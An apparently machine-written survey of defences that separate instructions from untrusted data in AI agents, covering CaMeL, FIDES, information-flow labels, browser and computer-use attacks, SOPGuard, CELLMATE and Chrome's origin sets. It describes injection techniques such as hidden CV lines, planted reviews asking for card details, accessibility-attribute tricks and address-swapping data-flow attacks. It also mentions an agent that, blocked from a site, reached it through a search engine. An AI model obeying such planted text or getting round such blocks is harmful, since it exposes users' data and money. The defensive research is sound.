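# Separating instructions from untrusted data in agents that browse, use computers and keep long-term memory

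## What does it mean to separate an agent's instructions from its data?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. The user states the task, the model picks a tool (search the mailbox, read a file, send a message), and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Strangers write much of the material that tools add, including emails, web pages and shared documents. Prompt injection is text or images in this material that make the agent do what an attacker wants. Control/data separation is a design meant to prevent this by letting only trusted input decide which actions the agent takes. Untrusted input can only supply values for those actions.

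Databases have a similar, older problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers can fix this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the contents of the field as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent fix. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token, and nothing in that process marks one part as the command. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, and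 advises developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do.

### Why training and filters leave the gap open

Most defences try to teach the model the missing boundary between instructions and data, or to screen attacks out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such defences with attacks tuned to each. Most of the twelve had reported attack success near zero. Some guard against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. One defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, had held fixed attacks to about 1% success, but an automated search for better wording succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model fine-tuned to resist injections, attack success rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Human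 attackers, from an online contest with over 500 participants, succeeded in every scenario.

Those models were from 2025, and newer ones are much harder to fool with attacks written in advance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public contest in which people attacked the models live, succeeding in 4.82% of chats in tool-use scenarios and 3.13% in computer-use ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, attacks carried over from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

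That last figure comes from replaying old attacks, which nobody had adapted to the newer models, and adaptation makes a large difference. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) first ran fixed injections against seven agents, on 1,024 tasks, and between 0.49% and 4.00% succeeded. Then the attacker got up to 64 attempts per task and could revise the text after each. Success rose to 30.66% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and at least 78.81% against the other five. (Sonnet 5 did far better, at 7.90%, when the attacker had to change something in an application and not just the agent's answer.)

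Kurakin and colleagues used a swarm of cooperating agents, with shared notes and a leaderboard, to search for successful prompt injections. The swarm could reliably trigger tool calls of the attacker's choosing, even in models that earlier tests had rated robust, and every target was more vulnerable when the attacking model was more capable. The result shows that text in a tool result can still determine an agent's next action. It doesn't show that the agents would have done damage, because the target calls were random and mostly harmless.

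Filters can also make an agent less useful. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the PIGuard filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

Defences that sit outside the model have a better record so far, but the evidence is thin. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such defence, Progent, against a single hand-written adaptive attack, which succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The paper calls the contrast with in-model defences suggestive rather than conclusive, and one attack template can hardly support a stronger claim. The better argument for such designs is structural, since cleverer wording gives an attacker no new way to choose the agent's actions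 if the model that picks them never reads the attacker's text.

### Two models and a controller

The later designs build on a pattern that Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It splits the assistant into two models. A privileged model, the planner, takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

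Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The planner issues a call to fetch it, and the controller stores the text as $VAR1. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the real text, runs the quarantined model on it and stores the output as $VAR2. Finally, the planner issues an instruction to display $VAR2. The planner handles only these placeholders, called opaque variables, and never receives the text they stand for. Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the output is one of those categories and pass it to the planner.

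Willison also called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, it fails if any untrusted text leaks into the planner, and an attacker could still use the assistant to persuade the user to copy private data somewhere. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes another flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers found later. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The planner's steps are correct and remain unchanged, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the attacker.

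Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) define control-flow integrity as a guarantee that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. The dual-model pattern provides this guarantee, but it does not prevent data-flow attacks, which leave the plan intact and feed it false values.

### Labels and how they combine

To limit data-flow attacks, a system has to track where values come from. A label on a piece of data records how trustworthy its source is (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) both describe the simplest scheme, in which integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U) and confidentiality is either public (L) or secret (H). Each pair is ordered from less to more restrictive, written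 T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. Anything derived from two inputs takes the more restrictive level for integrity and for confidentiality, an operation called the join and written ⊔. A summary of a trusted memo and an untrusted web page is therefore untrusted (T ⊔ U = U).

Labels can be made finer by listing people. A confidentiality label can list everyone who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both, so the join of two reader sets is their intersection. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written the data, and the join of two writer sets is their union. Nobody can tell precisely which parts of its input a language model used for a given output, so the safe rule is to give the output the join of the labels on everything the model read.

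Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model applies the same reasoning to the program that reads the data. Its strict rule forbids a program from reading data of lower integrity than its own, because that data could corrupt what the program does next. A milder variant allows the read but then lowers the program's integrity to match the data's. Willison's planner follows the strict rule. Under the milder rule, an agent could open a stranger's email but would then lose permission to make payments, send messages or delete anything for the rest of the task.

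Enforced strictly, these rules would stop most useful work, so systems allow two kinds of exception. Endorsement marks an untrusted value as trusted, and declassification releases secret data to more readers. The safety of each exception depends on who controls it. For example, an endorsement is robust if the value being checked cannot influence the check.

### CaMeL: the whole plan first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with labels. Take the request "email Bob the address in this document", where the address is a postal one and Bob is in the user's contact list. The planner receives the request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the entire plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

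```
doc     = read_document("moving.docx")
address = quarantined_model("Find the postal address", doc)
bob     = find_contact("Bob")
send_email(recipient=bob.email, subject="Address", body=address)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter stores every value with its Sources (where it came from) and its Readers (who may read it). Suppose outsiders can edit the document, and Bob, Carol and the user may read it.

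| Value | Source | Integrity | Readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plan and the subject line | The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| `doc` | The shared document | Untrusted | User, Bob, Carol |
| `address` | Derived from `doc` | Untrusted | User, Bob, Carol |
| `bob.email` | The user's contact list | Trusted | User, Bob |

The system checks the policy when the agent calls a tool, before the tool runs. Reading the document needs no permission. For `send_email`, a sensible policy requires that the recipient be trusted and that everyone who gets the message be allowed to read its body. Bob's email address comes from the contact list and he is allowed to read the document, so the email goes out even though its body is untrusted.

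If an attacker adds a hidden instruction to the document to forward the user's mailbox, it has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools. If the plan had also taken Bob's email address from the document, the recipient would carry an untrusted label, and the interpreter would refuse the call or ask the user to approve it. But a hidden line with a false postal address would work. The quarantined model would return the false address, and the agent would email it to Bob with every label correct and the policy satisfied. A stricter policy could require the email body to be trusted, but that would block the legitimate task as well as the attack.

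Somebody has to write and maintain these policies. Willison and CaMeL's designers also worry that users who must approve too many exceptions will end up approving everything. The timing of the checks is also a weakness, because a plan that is bound to fail may run for a long time before it reaches the forbidden call. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore translate the plan into a finite-state model and check it before any tool runs. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, get similar guarantees from a programming language's type system. They report that their agent completes more tasks than CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections.

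### FIDES: one step at a time

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, has the planner choose one action per turn so that it can react to what the tools return. The conversation carries a label, which starts as trusted and public. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the conversation's. It puts any field that would raise the conversation's label into a store and gives the planner an opaque variable in its place, but lets the planner read all other fields.

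For the email to Bob, the planner calls the document tool and might get back a readable file name and a variable for the text. It runs the quarantined model on that variable and gets a second variable holding the postal address. Then it calls `send_email` with Bob's contact entry and the second variable, and FIDES fills in the contents before the policy check. No untrusted text has entered the conversation, so the decision to send is trusted, but the email body is still labeled untrusted.

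The check combines two policies. The first requires any consequential action, meaning one that uses the user's authority, to come from a trusted context. It can require the same of all the action's arguments or only some, such as the recipient. The second allows data to go only to people whom its label lists as readers. If a developer enforces only the first policy, secrets can still leave, but only through a decision that no untrusted text has influenced, which can therefore be presumed intentional. This is a controlled form of declassification. If a developer enforces only the second, an injection can still steer the agent but cannot send data to people who have no right to it. Even together, the policies track data values but not the agent's choice of which tools to call, so an outsider who can watch those calls may infer something from their sequence.

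Some tasks have no fixed sequence of calls. If the user wants the agent to look for a meeting request in the last three emails and enter it in the calendar, the next step depends on what the emails contain. The planner can open the variable that holds the emails, but then the conversation becomes untrusted and later consequential calls fail, as under Biba's milder rule. FIDES also lets the planner open only a yes/no answer from the quarantined model, whose output is constrained to those two values. The label also records the value's type, which can be yes/no, a choice from a fixed list, or free text. A policy may endorse a yes/no answer because the attacker controls only one bit, although a wrong answer can still put a false meeting in the calendar.

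Neither CaMeL nor FIDES handles tasks well when the untrusted file itself lists the steps to take. Letting the file choose the actions is dangerous for ordinary agents too. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, *AutoDojo* reached 66.7% attack success on banking tasks in which the user did not specify the action, and 13.9% on fully specified ones.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o. A basic agent without policy checks fell for 152 injections. With checks on, no genuine attack succeeded against any of their agents, the basic one included. So the checks supply the security, and the variables win back some of the work that the checks would otherwise block. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody attacks:

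| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Travel is the exception because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES rose to 68% on Travel. These tests used a fixed attack, which would be a serious objection if the defense were a filter. It matters less here because the policy uses labels rather than wording, so its protection depends on the labels being correct.

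### What both designs take for granted

CaMeL and FIDES assume that tool results arrive labelled, that each tool has a known effect, and that labels need to last for only one run.

Labelling is manageable with typed tools. A wrapper around the email tool can mark the body as untrusted and, if the mail server has authenticated the sender, the sender's address as trusted. But Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, an advantage no deployed system has. By contrast, an agent that has to order the best-reviewed laptop from an online shop receives the page as one document or picture, with no labels to separate the shop's own buttons, customers' reviews, an advertisement and the user's saved card number.

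A policy for `send_email` can refer to the recipient because the recipient is one of the tool's arguments. Foerster and colleagues point out that a click at given coordinates has no fixed meaning, because the same call can log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen at that spot. A planner that isn't allowed to see the screen has to account for all these possibilities in advance.

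CaMeL attaches labels to the variables of a single program, and the FIDES implementation assigns them when a tool reads the data. Neither system needs labels to last longer if the agent forgets everything between tasks. But suppose the shopping agent saves a reviewer's claim about a laptop as a note on Monday and reads the note back on Friday. The label on Friday will depend on how someone has classified the notes file, regardless of who wrote the review.

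## Why do web pages and screenshots break this separation?

Take the agent that has to order the best-reviewed laptop. It opens a product page in the shop, and Playwright, a common browser-automation tool, turns the page into text that looks roughly like this:

```
- heading "Aurora 14 laptop, £899" [ref=e1]
- button "Buy now" [ref=e2]
- paragraph "Saved card ending 4471" [ref=e3]
- paragraph "Review: quiet, fast, great screen" [ref=e4]
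- button "Reply to review" [ref=e5]
- link "Sponsored: laptop bags" [ref=e6]
```

The agent can click an element by giving its reference, such as e2. The shop wrote the heading and the buttons, a customer wrote the review, and an advertiser supplied the sponsored link. Only the user and the shop should be able to read the card number. The text has no labels showing who wrote each part or who should be able to read it.

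### One page, several authors

An email tool can take its labels from the message's headers. However, as *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains, a browser has little information about an element's source beyond its origin, which is the scheme, host and port of the web address. The shop's heading, the customer's review and the saved card number all have the same origin. The advertisement may have a different one if the shop loads it in an iframe, a separate page embedded in the main one. Only the shop's operator knows for certain which of the other elements contain customers' text.

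This kind of mixing is normal. In *Prismata*, Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from over 1,500 of the most visited websites.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes another advantage of typed tools. A planner can choose an email tool by reading the developer's description of it, before any email arrives. A web page has no separate description of its controls, so the agent discovers the "Buy now" button by reading the same page that contains the review.

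### The meaning of a click

On the laptop page, `click(x, y)` could buy the laptop, open a reply to the reviewer or follow the advertisement, depending on what is at those coordinates.

Using element references instead of coordinates helps a little, because the software around the model can look up e2 and find a button called "Buy now". But that name is only text, and the page's scripts and the shop's server determine what happens after the click. Zverev and colleagues point out that the surrounding software can't predict this. The click might load another page, send a request to a different site or delete an account.

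Keystrokes have the same problem. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) notes that a keystroke's effect depends on which element is in focus. Pressing Enter might start a new line in a comment box or submit an order. Treating every click and keystroke as a payment would interrupt the user constantly, while treating them all as harmless would leave the payment unprotected.

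### Looking before each step

In the earlier email example, the FIDES planner never had to read the shared document. It kept the text in a variable and passed it on. The shopping agent can't do this with the whole page, because it has to read the page to find the button. It also needs to see the page again after every action, so Playwright returns an updated version after each click.

If the system treats each view as a single tool result, the view's label is the join of the labels of everything in it. One customer review makes the view untrusted (T ⊔ U = U), and one saved card number makes it secret (L ⊔ H = H). Once the planner has read that view, all its later decisions in the task are untrusted too. The agent could still scroll and compare prices, but a policy that requires a trusted context for purchases would stop it at "Buy now" until the user approved. It would probably also need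 approval to log in, add the laptop to the basket and choose a delivery address.

The opposite choice is to trust everything that comes from the shop's origin. The agent can then buy the laptop without interruption, but a review can also trigger a purchase, even though every label is correct under the policy. Private data raises a similar problem. If the whole page has one list of permitted readers, either the card number becomes as public as the reviews or the reviews become as secret as the card number. In an example from Villa and colleagues that combines both dangers, a planted review tells the agent to reply to it with the user's card details.

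A planner could avoid reading the page by writing its whole plan in advance, although an attacker may still be able to influence which of the plan's branches the agent follows, which is called branch steering. If the planner does read the page, the system needs to label different parts of it separately. How feasible that is depends partly on the form in which the agent receives the page.

### The DOM, the accessibility tree and pixels

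Agents read pages in three main forms. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 open-source web-agent projects and found that 67.7% could use text, 39.8% could use images, and some could use both.

The DOM is the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code. It is the richest of the three because it records which elements sit inside which others and includes the developer's names for them. A container called `review-card`, for example, suggests that the text inside it comes from a customer. However, *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports that the raw DOM quickly becomes impractical to give to a model on realistic sites. The DOM can also contain things that a person looking at the page would never see. Seip and colleagues describe an attack called EIA, which adds invisible form fields to the page. The DOM also exists only for web content, so it doesn't help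 with ordinary desktop programs.

The accessibility tree, which browsers and operating systems produce for screen readers, is much shorter. Each entry can give an element's type, text, state (such as whether a box is ticked) and position, according to *OSWorld* (2024). Desktop programs have accessibility trees too, but their quality depends on the developers. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens used for computer-use agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, rising to 73% for input controls. The 43% figure may be somewhat too high, because the data doesn't distinguish decorative images from meaningful ones.

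Elements can also be missing from the tree. *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (2024) describes a three-dots menu icon that was visible on the screen but absent from the tree. In another example, the description given to the agent included background elements that nobody could click.

The page itself can also change the tree, which is more worrying for security. Seip and colleagues explain that the `aria-hidden` attribute removes elements from the tree, while `aria-owns` moves them under a different parent. Suppose a system trusts everything inside the shop's "product details" container. If `aria-owns` moves a review into that container, the system will trust the review too, even though the review is somewhere else on the page. A third attribute, `aria-label`, supplies text for screen readers that needn't appear on the screen. Seip and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by Johnson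 and colleagues that placed its triggers in this attribute.

*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering desktop, mobile and web tasks, uses screenshots by default because they are available for almost any program. Screenshots show roughly what the user would see, but they contain only pixels, with no record of where one element ends and another begins, or of who supplied each one. If an online shop lets customers post pictures in reviews, a picture of a "Buy now" button may look exactly like the real button.

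Some agents use screenshots and accessibility trees together so that each can fill gaps in the other, but the two don't match up automatically. *Spider2-V* (2024), a benchmark of data-science tasks, dealt with this by drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot and adding the same numbers to the tree. The agent can use these numbers to match each line of text to its button, but not to determine who wrote the text.

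Switching between text and images doesn't remove the danger either. Wu and colleagues tested the open-source agent Browser Use with text and with images. Prompt injections succeeded 35.38% of the time with text and 40.55% with images. Deceptive page designs, such as misleading pop-ups and preselected options, succeeded 37.13% of the time with text and 36.17% with images.

A page's format affects which attacks a filter catches. *BrowseSafe++* gave detectors the same injected pages as HTML (the code from which the browser builds the DOM), as simplified text and as an accessibility tree. Of the attacks that the model GPT-OSS 20B detected, it flagged 18.49% in only one of the three formats.

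### How well the attacks work

The public web already contains injections. Seip and colleagues cite a 2026 crawl by Khodayari and colleagues that found 15,300 in 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one per 78,000. *BrowseSafe++* contains 32,187 test cases built from injections that a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. Neither figure measures how often these injections succeed against real users.

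Early attacks on computer-use agents were simple. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) added pop-ups to two standard test environments. The agents clicked them 86% of the time on average, and task success fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups didn't help, and neither did labelling the pop-ups as advertisements.

Other attacks don't need readable instructions. *MIP against Agent* (2025) altered small regions of the screen so that an agent would take harmful actions when it captured them in a screenshot. The altered regions worked across different user requests and screen layouts, and against several agents. WebInject, which *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes, changes a page's appearance to steer the agent towards the attacker's task. It calculates those changes from the agent's internal parameters, which outsiders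 can't normally access in a commercial model.

A much easier attack worked on Perplexity's Comet, a commercial browser. In a 2025 demonstration that Zverev and colleagues cite, instructions in Reddit comments made Comet's agent leak sensitive data from the user's logged-in sessions. Brave, which makes a rival browser, published the demonstration.

Two benchmarks have made such tests more systematic. WASP plants injections in working copies of websites, and RedTeamCUA uses tasks that involve both websites and the operating system. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that RedTeamCUA's attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% against the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

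Seip and colleagues adapted tasks from both benchmarks and ran them on agents with newer models and no special defence. They also wrote 78 tasks of their own, in which the attacker replaces a correct value with a false one of the same kind. One of these false values is a link to a malicious copy of a software repository, and another is an email address that resembles a colleague's. These are the percentages of tasks in which the attack succeeded:

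| Tasks | Number | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted from WASP | 42 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Adapted from RedTeamCUA | 65 | 46.2 | 38.5 |
| Replaced values | 78 | 43.6 | 38.5 |

The Qwen figures count a success in any of three runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna had only one run, so the table doesn't show which model is safer. The differences between the rows are more informative. In the WASP tasks, the agent had to comment on a post or react to it, which it could do without reading the injection. In the RedTeamCUA tasks, the injection was presented as a necessary step in the user's own task, such as installing a package. Ordering the best-reviewed laptop is closer to the RedTeamCUA tasks, because the agent has to use what customers wrote to choose one.

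The strongest models did better. Seip and colleagues also ran ten tasks that they considered hard through Anthropic's computer-use service, with its safety filters on. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack and completed all ten user tasks. Two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague by email. The Opus 5 result is encouraging, but ten tasks is a small sample, and an attack that works a quarter of the time would still fail all ten times in about 6% of such tests. Persistence also helps attackers. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded far more often once the attacker could revise each injection.

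Failure to recognise an attack explains only some of these results. *BrowseSafe++* asked fifteen models to classify pages as safe or injected, and separately had them carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also labelled the page as injected in the classification test.

An agent can also act unsafely when nobody has given it a bad instruction. Wu and colleagues included pages with no injected or deceptive text. On one of them, an agent that was supposed to select a course filled in an unrelated credit-card field. A filter for injected instructions would not have prevented this, because the page contained none. Excluding tasks the agent couldn't perform anyway, SeeAct, an open-source agent that works from screenshots, took the unsafe action on 50.00% of the pages without injected text and 49.37% of those with it. Based on the agents'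 logs, Wu and colleagues suggest that obvious attack phrases sometimes trigger a model's safety training, while an ordinary-looking form field doesn't.

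## Is the browser's own boundary between websites enough?

Browsers already separate websites through the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one page from reading data from another page unless both have the same origin. Two pages have the same origin if their protocol, hostname and port all match, so switching from http to https, dropping the "www" or using port 8080 instead of port 80 produces a different origin. If a user has their bank and a malicious site open, the malicious site's scripts can't read the bank balance.

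The same-origin policy restricts scripts, not users. A user can copy a bank balance and paste it into a forum, and the browser treats this as intentional. An agent that browses with the user's logins can do the same thing. It reads the bank's page, keeps the text in its conversation history, and may type it into the forum ten minutes later. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read anything across origins. An injection in a forum post can therefore obtain data that a script on the same page could not read.

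### What agents in existing browsers could reach

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. Four of the agents read text in iframes from other origins: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Google's Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox ignored all iframes, even those from the page's own origin. But Edge's agent was the only one that freely read other tabs from different origins.

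Some agents could do more than read visible text. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could both read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome also ran JavaScript inside other origins' iframes when the testers asked it to, so an attacker who hijacked it could run code there.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner got the Atlas agent to copy text from an embedded iframe into a form on the malicious page around it. They also got it to copy text from the surrounding page into a malicious iframe. The second attack is more worrying in practice because pages that hold private data usually can't be embedded with the user's login active, but many of them carry advertisements. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection.

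Roesner and Kohlbrenner found no working injection for Chrome, Claude for Chrome or Comet. The models behind those agents refused a crude request to do what the page said, but the agents had the access an attack would need, so the separation between sites depended on how well the model resisted. Claude for Chrome also had a different kind of boundary, which blocks the agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks, according to Anthropic guidance that Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite.

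*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* measured the problem with a benchmark called SOPBench. In a typical test, the agent handles private data on one page, such as a pharmacy account or an inbox. It then does an ordinary task on a page from another origin, such as replying to a Reddit post. An attacker has planted an injection on that second page asking for the private data. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted. The benchmark pairs ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination, nearly all of them synthetic.

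Leak rates varied a lot by destination. With hand-written injections, BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, running GPT-5.4, leaked data to Reddit pages in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the kind of private page. For Google Forms, where the attacker can control the whole form, it leaked data in 81% to 100% of runs. An automated search for better injection wording raised the Reddit range to 31% to 73%. The commercial browsers had to be tested manually, so each pairing got only three runs. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92 of 150.

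SOPBench also includes cases with no attacker. The page contains an iframe from another origin, and the user asks the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box on it. BrowserOS copied the iframe's private data into the box every time, with all three models tested. According to the paper, the user asked for a summary of the whole page but never asked to move data between sites, and a user who doesn't know that part of the page comes from another site can hardly have authorised it. The agent leaked nothing when it visited two clean pages one after the other.

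### SOPGuard

The same paper proposes SOPGuard, which extends the same-origin policy to whatever the agent types. Suppose the agent has just ordered the laptop, and the user now asks it to answer a question on a hardware forum.

When the agent read the shop's pages, SOPGuard stored the text in a database and labelled it with the shop's origin. If the agent then produces something new from that text, such as a summary of the order, SOPGuard works out which stored entries the summary draws on. The summary gets the union of their origins:

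O(summary) = O(entry 1) ∪ O(entry 2) ∪ …

Before the agent fills in the reply box, SOPGuard looks up the origins of the text the agent is about to write. If any origin differs from the forum's, SOPGuard shows a pop-up that names the sites involved and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer. Approval makes the agent's automatic copying more like the user's own copy and paste.

The difficult step is deciding which entries a text draws on. The safe rule is to combine the labels on everything the model has read. In a long browsing session, that would attach the shop's origin to every later message, and the user would get a pop-up for almost everything the agent typed on another site. SOPGuard therefore prompts the agent's own model to identify the entries it used.

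GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 identified origins accurately, scoring at least 0.955 on average with up to ten origins involved. The score is the number of origins named by both the model and human annotators, divided by the number named by either. But the label now depends on the judgement of a model that may have just read the attacker's text. The paper tested injections that told the model to name the destination page as the only source. Hand-written injections barely raised the violation rate, and optimised ones raised it slightly, after many more attempts. Text copied word for word already has an entry in the database, so SOPGuard can look up its origin without using the model. An attacker might therefore do better by getting the agent to reword the data first.

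On SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to 0.00. It added 2.07% to 5.79% to the running time and made no statistically detectable difference to how many tasks the agent completed. A transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so the result shows that the check caught the unauthorised transfers but gives little evidence of whether a busy person would read the pop-up before clicking "Approve". Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older studies in which users missed or ignored security warnings, and behaved less securely when prompted often.

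In the paper's tests, tracking origins still worked much better than looking for injections. None of the five detectors tested on the destination pages was accurate on both injected and clean pages. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the injected pages, depending on the site. WARD missed at most 2%, but it also flagged between 26% and 47% of clean pages. And no injection detector can help when the agent leaks data without an injection.

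### Rules on network requests

SOPGuard checks text being sent to another site. Clicking "Buy now" sends no such text, so a review that makes the agent buy something never triggers a pop-up.

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) puts the boundary at the network instead. A click can change something on a website's server only if the browser sends an HTTP request. Adding a login key to a GitLab account, for example, sends a request to a particular address however the agent reached the button. Rules on the agent's own tools are easier to get around. When Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

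Someone still has to define what each request means. CELLMATE relies on an "agent sitemap", in which a website's developers list and name the requests that matter for security. The example for Amazon includes ViewCart, UpdateCart and PlaceOrder. The developers, or another trusted party, then write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition. At the start of a task, a language model reads only the user's request and the available policies, and picks the smallest set of policies the task needs. After the user confirms the choice, nothing the agent reads can change it. A browser extension checks each request against the chosen policies.

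A spending limit shows how much detail this takes. Suppose the user lets the agent check out on Amazon if the total is at most $50:

- The total appears on the checkout page but not in the order request. The extension has to read it from the page and remember it, because the page has gone by the time the browser sends the order.
- If the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, the remembered total may be out of date. CELLMATE slows the agent down so that the page can catch up.
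- An agent could place two orders of $49 each. To prevent this, the policy also needs a limit on the number of orders.

CELLMATE blocked the prompt injections in the WASP benchmark and increased response times by 7.25% to 15%. The best models chose and filled in the right policies more than 94% of the time. The main burden falls on websites. Meng and colleagues wrote a sitemap for 51 of GitLab's functions by hand, and an incomplete or incorrect sitemap leaves the user no safer than before. Users also have to name the site. An agent told to "purchase a coffee maker" instead of "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" gets no access at all.

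By design, CELLMATE doesn't track whether untrusted content influenced a request. If the user has allowed one order of up to £1,000, a false review can still lead the agent to buy the wrong laptop for £950. Meng and colleagues argue that the design defeats branch steering because it never relies on the page's buttons to interpret an action. Their argument holds when the attacker's branch ends in a forbidden request, but not when both branches end in a permitted order, as they do with the two laptops.

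### Chrome's origin sets and its critic

In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, a design Google has built into Chrome to limit which origins an agent can access during each task. A component called the gating function selects the origins relevant to the task and sorts them into two sets. The agent can read content from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome withholds content from all other origins, including iframes, so the agent would not see the laptop-bag advertisement if its origin were unrelated to the task. To visit a new origin, the agent needs approval from the gating function, which is not exposed to untrusted web content.

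Origin sets let an agent work across sites without a pop-up for every transfer. If the task is to add a recipe's ingredients to a shop's basket, the recipe site and the shop are both in the task's set, and data can flow to the shop. However, a hijacked agent can move data from any readable site in the set to any writable one.

A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before Chrome carries it out and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. It receives information about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. Parker names Willison's two-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations, but Chrome's planner, unlike theirs, reads the page, and the critic can only accept or reject the planner's proposals. The critic should reject an attempt to open the user's email during a laptop purchase, but it has much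 less reason to reject a click on "Buy now", even if a false review determined which laptop is in the basket.

Chrome adds several other checks to these two. It asks the user before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or hand the last step to the user. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome accepts only known public addresses, because an invented address could carry private data to an attacker's server. A classifier also scans each page for injections.

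It is hard to judge how well this works because Parker describes automated attacks on the system but gives no success rates. The first version was also simpler than the design, tracking only the read-writable set. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing several weeks after the post, found that Chrome's agent could read iframes from other origins. They add that it is unclear how the gating function determines what is relevant, or how well it withstands malicious input.

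### Harmless transfers and dangerous ones

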